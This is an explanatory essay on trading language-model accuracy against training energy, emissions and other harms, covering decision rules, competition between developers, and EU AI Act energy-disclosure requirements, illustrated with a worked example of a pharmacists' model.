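These interviews support an objection to inferring people's values from their choices. The student who uses the computer may care more about the climate than about the result, but needs to keep the supervisor's support. Other people copy the settings from the last project or have never seen an electricity figure. In such cases the number of tokens reflects habit, lack of knowledge or pressure from others, and it would be unfair to say that the person ranks accuracy above the environment.

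Competition can even produce a result that none of the competitors wants. Suppose two companies would both prefer to stop at 1.6 trillion tokens, but each expects to lose its users if it stops there and the other goes on to 16 trillion. Both will then train on 16 trillion tokens, using an extra 1,170 MWh between them, and neither will gain an advantage.

One reply is to look for the order of values in the outcome instead of in anyone's mind. *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) argues that training longer on more data trades the benefits of a model against the interests of animals, future generations and people in vulnerable places. It holds that AI systems and the rules that permit them embody such rankings, drawing on the philosopher Nancy Fraser's view that institutions can treat some groups as less important. Similarly,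 a building with steps at its only entrance keeps wheelchair users out even if the architect never thought about them.

This is a good reason to examine outcomes, but it changes the meaning of "hierarchy". A ranking built into an outcome doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, and persuading individuals may not change it. The two companies in the example need an agreement or a rule that binds them both. If the cause is ignorance, telling developers how much electricity training uses may be enough. A developer who knows this and keeps training, despite having little to lose by stopping earlier, has come much closer to showing a real preference.

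### What the public and developers say they value

Surveys avoid some of these problems because people can state their priorities without risking a job. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to represent the American public, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 people who work on AI. Participants picked the five most important of 12 values. They then judged values in specific situations, such as a clinic predicting disease or a streaming company recommending films, and said which of two conflicting values the developers should put first.

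AI practitioners rated the values as less important on average than the other groups did. They chose fairness more often than the public, which put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. Participants disagreed most about conflicts between fairness and performance. Liberal participants tended to choose fairness and conservative participants performance, according to Jakesch's (2023) summary of the survey, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*.

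The public therefore cares about accuracy too, as developers do. People who depend on a medical model have good reason to want it to work. But the survey can't settle the conflict between accuracy and energy, because none of the five conflicts that participants judged involved sustainability, even though it was one of the 12 values. The survey paper also warns that opinion research can't replace ethical reasoning. A majority might, for example, accept pollution that affects only other people.

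### From values to a training specification

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, uses the term "values hierarchy" differently. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), it means a structure with values at the top, norms below them, and design requirements at the bottom. In his example of housing for hens, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space, which leads to a minimum floor area per hen. The levels run from general to specific, and no value has to rank above another.

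Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model will answer pharmacists' questions about medicines. Part of its specification might look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration.

| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' health | The model should rarely give a wrong dose | At least 99% correct on a test written by pharmacists |
| Environmental sustainability | Training should cause low emissions | At most 100 MWh, on a grid below 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour |
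| Privacy | The model shouldn't reveal personal details | No duplicated passages in the data, and no success in attempts to extract planted records |

In each row, the entries become more specific from left to right, and each entry is the reason for the one to its right. The team caps electricity at 100 MWh for the sake of low emissions, and wants low emissions for the sake of the environment. Logic alone doesn't determine the steps in either direction, because people who all care about the environment could defend a cap of 50 MWh or 300 MWh.

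Now suppose someone adds the requirement that loss must not exceed 1.95. With the 2022 constants, this takes about 14 trillion tokens and 570 MWh, which exceeds the cap. But the loss requirement exists only to prevent wrong doses, and further training on medical texts, or letting the model look up doses in a database, might do that with much less electricity. If so, only the requirements conflict, and the team can still protect both health and the environment. The team needs to rank those values only if every way of preventing wrong doses exceeds the cap.

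### Accuracy for the sake of health or knowledge

Defenders of long training runs can use the same structure against Dotan and Milli. People usually want accuracy for what it makes possible, such as a correct diagnosis that saves a patient or a correct prediction that advances science. Setting accuracy against moral values therefore misdescribes the choice, which may be between the health of patients and the health of people near a power plant.

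This is often right, and it can change the conclusion. At the rates in the previous section, the extra 585 MWh in the longest run would cause about 0.055 deaths from warming and air pollution together. The extra training would roughly offset those deaths if it prevented one death in every 18 such runs, and a medical model might easily prevent more.

But the defence works only for accuracy that serves health. A lower loss might also produce slightly better film recommendations, or nothing that users notice, like the improvements at Booking.com that stopped adding business value. Someone who relies on this argument should be able to say which mistakes the extra training will remove and who will benefit. Only 15% of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read connected their work to a social need.

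Accuracy can also work against the value it is supposed to serve. If a model predicts more accurately which patients will miss appointments, a clinic could use the same improvement to arrange transport for them or to turn them away. Basic research is harder to judge because nobody knows in advance what it will be useful for, so some of it deserves support as a contribution to knowledge. That justifies some energy-intensive experiments, but not every repetition of a known training method with more computation.

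### Whether the price already covers the energy

A team may also leave energy out of its discussions because the price of computing already includes it. If a chip-hour costs $2, electricity included, the extra 486,000 chip-hours in the longest run cost about $970,000. That cost counts against the longer run even if nobody mentions energy.

The bill usually leaves out much of the harm from emissions. In the example, the extra electricity causes 234 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. At $190 a tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's central estimate from 2023, the damage comes to about $44,000, which would add less than 5% to the bill. A developer who counted this damage in full might therefore train just as long, so a team that doesn't mention energy isn't necessarily indifferent to it.

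But how much of the harm a price covers depends on the place. Power plants in the European Union have to pay for their carbon dioxide, while xAI could run its turbines in Southaven without paying the neighbours for the exhaust. A price also covers only harms that someone has tried to value in money, which may leave out most of the harm to wild animals and ecosystems.

### Judging the sustainability of AI itself

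In *Sustainable AI*, Aimee van Wynsberghe (2021) distinguished two subjects that people often confuse. "AI for sustainability" means using AI for environmental or social goals, such as providing clean energy. The "sustainability of AI" concerns the effects of developing and using AI itself, including the electricity used to train a model that helps protect forests. She argued that ethicists had neglected the second subject and that a system's good purpose doesn't excuse anyone from checking these effects.

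She also insisted that using AI is a choice. Nobody has to use it for every problem, so it is fair to ask whether a program that plays games is worth its emissions. She pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had no modern electricity while companies trained models to play Go. Stopping a training run in Iowa wouldn't light a house in Chad, which needs power lines or solar panels, moving as the comparison is. The money saved might help if someone sent it there.

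Some of her evidence was also weak. She presented the famous estimate of about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide as the result of training a single model, a common mistake. She also wrote that "tuning" a model takes more energy than training it, and suggested that policymakers shouldn't allow the tuning of large language models for tasks such as recruitment. But Strubell and colleagues were counting repeated training runs with different settings. Adjusting a finished model usually takes far less energy, as one later stage of Olmo 3's training did. Energy use is therefore a poor reason to keep language models out of recruitment, though there may be good ones.

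Van Uffelen and colleagues go further and ask when building a system is justified at all. They suggest that its benefits should outweigh its environmental impact, that it should do as much as possible for the people worst off, and that it should leave nobody below a minimum level of well-being. They would rule out systems that contribute nothing to well-being.

The requirement to help the worst off is too strict if it applies to each model separately. A system that helps Belgian hospitals read scans does little for the poorest people in the world, and some other project would always do more for them. The requirement makes better sense as a test of a country's policies as a whole, or in a weaker form that forbids developers from making the situation of the worst off worse. Van Uffelen and colleagues call their criteria a starting point and accept that they are vague.

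They also criticise AI ethics for considering only people. Many environmental philosophers hold that animals, and perhaps species and ecosystems, matter for their own sake. Suppose a data centre would drain a remote marsh that nobody visits or depends on. The developer has little reason to avoid draining it if only people matter, but a strong reason if the birds and frogs matter too.

The two views often lead to the same advice, since cutting emissions helps both people and animals. They differ most where few people live, which is also where companies can find cheap land. Duties to nature can also conflict with each other. A wind farm that replaces a coal plant protects many species from warming but kills some birds. Someone who cares about each bird may judge it differently from someone who cares about the survival of the species.

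### Ranking the parts of sustainability

Agreeing to make AI "sustainable" doesn't settle these conflicts, because the word covers environmental, social and economic goals. *Beware of sustainable AI! Uses and abuses of a worthy goal* (Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel, 2023) points out that the usual definitions don't rank these goals. It gives the hypothetical example of an AI program for protecting biodiversity that recommends moving people out of places where they have long lived. The program could serve the environmental goal but damage the social one.

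They prioritize environmental and social goals and treat economic growth mainly as a means to them. They also distinguish "thin" from "thick" sustainability. An AI system is sustainable in the thin sense if it does well in one respect, such as running on solar power. To be sustainable in the thick sense, it has to achieve good results and do little harm, both socially and environmentally. A chatbot that ran on clean power but spread false medical advice would be sustainable only in the thin sense.

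The distinction makes it harder for a company to call a product sustainable based on one good figure. It doesn't help a developer choose when no option does well in every respect, as is the case with most real choices. Treating the economy only as a means is also harder in practice than in theory, since a family that loses its income will feel the loss as a social harm.

Practitioners don't share a single ranking either. *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 203 people who work with machine learning. The largest group, 90 people (44%), ranked the environmental part of sustainability first. The economic part ranked second overall, ahead of the social part. The researchers had screened out people with little knowledge of sustainability, and they asked participants to rank its parts against each other, not against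 accuracy. Someone who put the environment first could therefore still care more about accuracy at work.

### Unstated premises in the research

Researchers who study AI's environmental impact often don't state their values. Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics in sustainable AI*, searched the Scopus database in March 2024 and found 742 publications in English, of which 92 dealt with AI's environmental impact in enough depth to analyse. Only 17 named an ethical principle or concept, most often justice or fairness. Six discussed the trade-off between energy or the environment and accuracy, and three considered not building or using a system as a possible solution.

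Most of the papers treated emissions as a problem for engineers. The most common proposal was more efficient software, which appeared 47 times, while only five papers mentioned water. A paper on efficient software doesn't need a theory of justice, but it does assume, without arguing the point, that the system is worth running. The search covered a single database and left out single-author books, so it may have missed some of the philosophical work. It also ended before the number of publications rose sharply.

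Kudina and colleagues also recorded who should act, according to the papers. Developers came up 73 times, policymakers 17 times and users 6 times. Many of the developers Görücü and colleagues interviewed thought managers, large technology companies or policymakers were responsible.

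## Making the decision and publishing the reasons

A developer who has estimated the gain in accuracy, the electricity use and the harm to other people still has to decide from those estimates how many tokens to train the model on. Several rules for this are common, and they don't all lead to the same choice.

### Pricing everything in money

One rule is to convert every benefit and harm into money and choose the run with the greatest net benefit. Carbon dioxide is the easiest to convert. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts the damage at $190 a tonne, so the longest run's emissions do about $49,000 of damage. That is less than 5% of the $1.08 million it costs to rent the chips at $2 an hour each, so counting it would seldom stop a run. The damage would equal the chip rental only if carbon dioxide were priced at about $4,150 a tonne.

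The $190 figure no longer guides American policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) describes an executive order of January 2025 that targeted such estimates, and the EPA later announced it was revisiting its own. According to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*, the administration told agencies to leave climate damage out of their calculations unless the law requires it. These decisions don't change the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. The same article puts earlier official figures between $42 and $190. At $42, the longest run's carbon would cost about $11,000, or 1% of the rental.

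*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that carbon prices have been too low to change how companies develop and use AI. Even at $190 a tonne, the carbon from a request that uses 0.3 watt-hours would cost about 0.002 cents. A carbon price is more likely to affect where a developer trains. The longest run's carbon would cost about $7,000 on the French grid instead of $49,000, so a developer who counted that cost would accept a rental price up to 4% higher there.

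The $49,000 leaves out air pollution. At the national rate that the MIT group's study implies, 650 MWh would cause about 0.0027 early deaths. If the developer values preventing a death at $10 million, that adds $27,000. But a national average is a poor guide to the risk for a family living half a mile from gas turbines. A dollar total also hides who bears the harm, because a $1,000 loss counts the same for a large company as for a landscaper earning $21 an hour. Any price put on privacy would be mostly guesswork, because nobody buys or sells protection from having strangers read their medical history.

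The biggest gap in a team's analysis is often the value of the benefits. Choosing the longest run over the middle one costs about $1 million more, including the carbon. That is a tenth of a cent per request over a billion requests, which even a small improvement might justify, but a dollar per request over a million. A team that calculates the harm carefully but describes the benefit only as "large" hasn't really applied the rule.

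### Emissions that AI might avoid elsewhere

Some people argue that AI's emissions are justified because AI will cut emissions in the rest of the economy. *Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025) estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could avoid emissions equal to about 5% of the world's energy-related total in 2035. *Green and intelligent* (Stern et al., 2025) estimated reductions of 3.2 billion to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 from changes in power, food and road transport. Either amount would be far larger than AI's present emissions.

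These are estimates of what could happen if companies and governments adopted the right applications, and the agency itself saw no momentum towards adoption on that scale. The research behind such hopes is also lopsided. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82% were positive overall. Most looked at particular applications, often ones designed to help the environment, and 92% of those studies were positive. Only 11% considered wider consequences such as rebound effects, and just 53% of those were positive. These percentages are shares of studies and don't measure how much carbon dioxide AI adds or saves.

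Some uses of AI can also raise emissions. Kunkel and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which AI and other digital tools cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%. Cheaper production can increase demand and slow the move to clean energy. A full account would subtract these added emissions from the emissions AI saves. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) doubt that anyone can do this for the whole world and recommend judging each system separately.

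For the developer in the example, that means showing that the model will avoid emissions, and that the longer training run will avoid more than the shorter one. Software that balances a power grid may save a lot of carbon, but the developer can't count those savings toward a general chatbot. The longest run emits 234 tonnes more than the middle one, so training on the last 14.4 trillion tokens would have to save at least that much more.

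### Adding up weighted scores

A team can avoid putting dollar amounts on its values by scoring each option from 0 to 10 on each value and adding the scores, with more weight on the values it considers more important. Suppose accuracy and energy count equally. The option with the lowest predicted loss gets 10 for accuracy, the one with the highest gets 0, and the rest fall in between in proportion. The team scores energy the same way, giving 10 to the option that uses the least. Suppose someone then adds a run of 160 trillion tokens that nobody intends to carry out.

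| Tokens | Average score with three options | Average score with four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 trillion | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.6 trillion | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 16 trillion | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| 160 trillion | – | 5.0 |

With the added run included, the 16-trillion-token run now ranks above the 1.6-trillion-token run, although neither has changed. The added run would use 6,500 MWh, which stretches the energy scale so far that 650 MWh scores almost as well as 65 MWh.

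The team can prevent this by fixing both ends of each scale in advance, for example at 0 and 1,000 MWh. Each point for energy then stands for 100 MWh, and the weights set an exchange rate between energy and loss. The team has to defend that rate as it would a price in dollars. Adding scores also lets a good result on one value make up for a bad result on another, so a model that leaks patients' records could still come first if it were accurate enough.

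### Putting one value first

Under strict priority, the most important value decides and the others only break ties. Exact ties are so rare that the second value almost never matters. A developer who puts saving energy first doesn't train a model at all. One who puts accuracy first picks the longest run, and would extend it to 160 trillion tokens if possible, because the predicted loss keeps falling.

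Züger and colleagues favour a ranking that puts the environment first, then society, then the economy, because people and businesses depend on a habitable planet. That dependence is a good reason to protect the climate as a whole. Züger and colleagues don't use the ranking as a rule for single decisions. Doing so would be absurd, since it would mean rejecting a life-saving model to save one kilowatt-hour.

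### Setting limits and stopping when the model is good enough

Priority makes more sense for requirements that a developer can meet in full, such as not revealing patients' records. The developer can set these limits first and then choose the most accurate option within them. With a cap of 100 MWh, the 8-billion-parameter model could train on about 2.5 trillion tokens and reach a predicted loss of 2.00. A cap of 40 tonnes of carbon dioxide gives the same result on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. On the French grid, the same cap would allow the longest run, which would emit 37 tonnes. If the aim is to protect the climate, the cap should be on emissions.

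Energy limits need their own justification, and they can be crude. A cap of 100 MWh rules out a run that uses 101 MWh, even if that run is much better. A company can split its work into several projects that each stay under the cap. A developer who seeks the most accuracy within the cap will use all the energy it allows, even when the last part of the training makes no difference to users.

The last problem disappears if the developer stops once the model is good enough for its purpose. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. In the earlier example of a model for pharmacists, the team wanted at least 99% correct on a test. If the middle run reaches that, the team has no reason to carry out the longest. But it has to plan for the shorter run from the start so that the training schedule fits.

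This rule depends on choosing a good threshold. If the model answers a million questions a year, 99% accuracy still leaves 10,000 wrong answers, which may be acceptable if a pharmacist checks every answer and dangerous if nobody does. A general assistant has no single purpose, so its developer would need thresholds for many tasks and might still miss an important one.

For most projects, a combination of methods works best. The developer can set limits on harms that nobody should have to accept, ask future users how accurate the model needs to be, and choose the option that uses the least energy while meeting both requirements. Prices remain useful for narrower questions, such as whether a cleaner site is worth a higher rent.

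### When values share no common scale

Two values are *incommensurable* if no single unit can measure both, just as no unit measures both length and weight. Many philosophers think some moral values are incommensurable, and accuracy and privacy are plausible examples. If these two are, the money rule and the scoring rule would fail even with complete data, because there is no correct exchange rate between them.

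Suppose a team can't say whether the middle run or the longest is better overall. If the two were exactly equal, cutting 1 MWh from the longest run would make it the better option. But the team would probably still be undecided, so it seems the two weren't equal. *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), by the philosopher Ruth Chang, uses this kind of argument to defend a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal, which is that two options are "on a par". Critics reply that the team may simply be uncertain, or that "better" is a vague word, like "bald".

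A developer can have good reasons for a choice even without a common unit for accuracy and energy. A thousand correct diagnoses, for example, clearly matter more than a gram of carbon dioxide. A developer can also check whether its choices are consistent. Suppose a company trains two similar models for equally important uses, and stops one at 1.6 trillion tokens and the other at 16 trillion. Reducing loss by a further 0.01 would take about 17 MWh for the first model and 380 MWh for the second. By training the first a little longer and the second less, the company could get the same average loss with much less electricity, however much it values a reduction in loss.

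We can work out an exchange rate from any choice between accuracy and energy, as the earlier calculation of 4 to 78 MWh for each 0.01 of loss shows. But that rate describes the choice and doesn't justify it. Someone who turns down a $10,000 job to care for a sick friend hasn't agreed to give up the friendship for $10,001.

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, train engineers and reviewers to handle conflicts between values. Participants first look for measures that serve several values at once, such as removing duplicate text, which protects privacy and saves energy. If a conflict remains, they have to explain which requirement matters most in that setting and why the loss to the other is acceptable. Two groups may reach different answers, but each has to give reasons that the other can examine.

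### Who should decide

The developer knows most about the model but also gains most from training it for longer. Customers know how accurate it has to be for their work, and they can refuse to buy a wasteful one. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models for use in German public administration and estimated that they use from 0.65 to 40.6 watt-hours per request. The estimates for some commercial models rest on guesses about their size, but the 63-fold range still gives customers a wide choice. At present, customers rarely use that choice well. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that German public bodies often choose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin.

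Regulators can bind every company at once and speak for people who aren't customers, though only within their own borders. Residents know what the noise and exhaust are like, but they can't easily judge whether a model needs another trillion tokens. Dividing the decision would make sense. Regulators, after hearing from residents, would set limits on pollution and the use of personal data, customers would say how accurate the model has to be, and the developer would choose the training run.

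*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) calls for a stricter system, in which a developer could release a model only after it passed a test of whether its social benefits justify its environmental harm. Such a test is reasonable for a run that uses as much electricity as a town. For the shortest run in the example, which uses less electricity than an American household does in a year, the assessment could easily cost more than the harm it prevented.

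### Why one company rarely stops early

Suppose the two competing companies in the earlier example each earn $10 million if both stop at 1.6 trillion tokens. Training to 16 trillion costs a company another $1 million, and if only one does so, it takes $3 million in business from its rival. The table shows the first company's earnings in this invented case.

| | Rival stops at 1.6 trillion | Rival trains to 16 trillion |
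|---|---|---|
| Company stops at 1.6 trillion | $10 million | $7 million |
| Company trains to 16 trillion | $12 million | $9 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $2 million more by training longer. The rival has the same incentive, so both train longer and each earns $9 million instead of the $10 million it would have earned if neither had. A carbon charge would remove the incentive only if it exceeded $2 million on the extra 234 tonnes, or about $8,500 a tonne.

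The money isn't all wasted, because users of both products get a better model. The pressure also depends on users noticing the difference. If they care more about price or speed, a company can stop early without losing anything. Where the pressure exists, Kunkel and colleagues expect industry-wide commitments to work better than promises by single firms, though they worry about greenwashing. Rivals who agree to limit their products may also break competition law, so a public rule would be safer.

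### What to publish

Other people can only judge a decision if they know what the developer knew. A useful report would include:

| What to publish | What readers can judge |
|---|---|
| Energy for experiments, main training, later training and each request | Whether the final run is a small part of the total |
| Location, and the grid's carbon intensity before credits for clean power | The emissions, and roughly who breathes the exhaust |
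| What each figure includes, such as servers, cooling and chip manufacture | Whether two models' figures are comparable |
| Smaller models and shorter runs tried, with their results | Whether less energy would have been enough |
| The reason for stopping where the developer did | Which values came first |

Even experts misread estimates whose boundaries are unclear. *Bridging the Gap* (Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues, 2025) repeats the common mistake of treating Strubell and colleagues' estimate for a whole design search as the footprint of training one model, BERT.

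### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which an annex says must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The Green Software Foundation puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

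This duty applies only to some training runs. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Only the longest of the three runs in the example exceeds it, at 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The Act also exempts most models released under a free and open-source licence from this documentation.

Many companies follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the training energy in megawatt-hours, how the developer measured it, and how and why the developer made its main design choices, with a recommended length of 200 words for the design choices. Authorities see these answers only on request and must keep them confidential. Businesses that build on the model get other parts of the form but not the energy figure. Publication is optional, according to *Global AI Governance Overview*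 (2025).

Developers may also enter "N/A" for energy if a chip or computing supplier hasn't given them the information they need. In October 2025 Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that this exemption violates the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). Lagodinsky has a good case, because the Act allows estimates based on computing resources, and a developer who rented 540,000 chip-hours can estimate the electricity to within a factor of about two.

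According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. She closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

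There is still no binding method for measuring energy. A Commission official told Euronews (2024) that the Commission could adopt one by law once it had a methodology, but the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency* lists the necessary standards as undelivered. The Commission has since consulted on how to measure energy in both training and use, and on a possible energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Measuring use would fill a gap, since *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) criticises the present rules for largely neglecting it. The code's form covers how much computation a model needs for a sample task, but not how much electricity.

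The law and the code haven't yet given customers or residents the figures they need. Between March and May 2026, Dalerci and colleagues checked what the developers of the 39 models in their study had published, and found no figure for training energy for 33 of them. Companies that had signed the code scored only slightly better on transparency overall, and mostly in areas other than energy. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because a company can comply without publishing anything.

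### Ratings and audits

A rating can save customers from interpreting megawatt-hours. *The environmental impact of ICT* recommends requiring a scheme like the AI Energy Score, which rates the efficiency of models. According to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*, the Commission approved energy ratings for data centres in September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council had two months to respond. Euronews' *EU moves to curb data centre energy and water use* (2026) reports that minimum standards will follow in 2027.

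A data centre's rating doesn't show whether a training run was worthwhile. If the data centre in the example cut its overhead for cooling and power supply from 20% to 10%, the longest run would use 54 MWh less, while choosing the middle run instead would save 585 MWh. The public may also be unable to see the data behind the rating. According to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026), the journalism group Lighthouse Reports has complained that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret.

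Auditors can examine the reasons as well as the numbers. Züger and colleagues' Impact-AI method uses interviews to find out what a project is meant to achieve, who had a say in it and what effects it has had, and then rates the answers. Outsiders carry it out once the system is in use, so the results can inform the next decision but come too late to shorten the training. Interviews are also a poor way to catch a false energy figure. Auditors would need meter readings or the supplier's records to do that, which fits Schön and colleagues' call for independent checks in place of self-reporting.

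An organisation that uses someone else's model can at least measure its own share of the energy use. *VERA* (2026) describes a tool that records the electricity used while an institution tests a model on its own hardware. The tool can't determine how much energy training used, which only the developer and its suppliers know.

### A statement of reasons

The statement below is for the pharmacists' model. Its test results and its figure for the energy used outside the main training are invented, and the other figures come from the running example.

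> We trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens to answer pharmacists' questions about medicines. Before training, we set a minimum of 99% on a test of 2,000 questions. It scored 99.2%, while a model with 3 billion parameters scored 97.1%. Training on 16 trillion tokens would have used about 585 MWh more and lowered the predicted loss by 0.04 to 0.07. We decided against it because 12 of the 16 wrong answers concerned medicines approved after we collected our text, and more text from the same period wouldn't correct them. A pharmacist checks every dose. Main training used 65 MWh, later training 10 MWh, and experiments and failed runs 220 MWh. These figures include servers and cooling but not chip manufacture. We trained in France, where electricity emits 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the total is about 17 tonnes before any credit for clean power. We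 removed duplicate passages, and our attempts to extract planted records failed. We didn't consult people who live near the data centre, and we don't know how much water it uses.

This is about as long as the EU form recommends for design choices, and it gives critics specific points to dispute. A patients' group could argue that 99% is too low, and a neighbour could object to the lack of consultation.

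A bad statement is harder to argue with because it commits the developer to so little. It might report the energy used in the final run but leave out the experiments, claim zero emissions because the developer bought solar power in another region, or compare the run with the world's electricity use. If the developer tried no smaller model, or chose the accuracy threshold after seeing the results, the stated reason probably had little to do with the decision. A reason that would justify any amount of training is also suspect. For example, "Accuracy is vital in medicine" is true, but it would justify training on 160 trillion tokens just as well as on 16 trillion.
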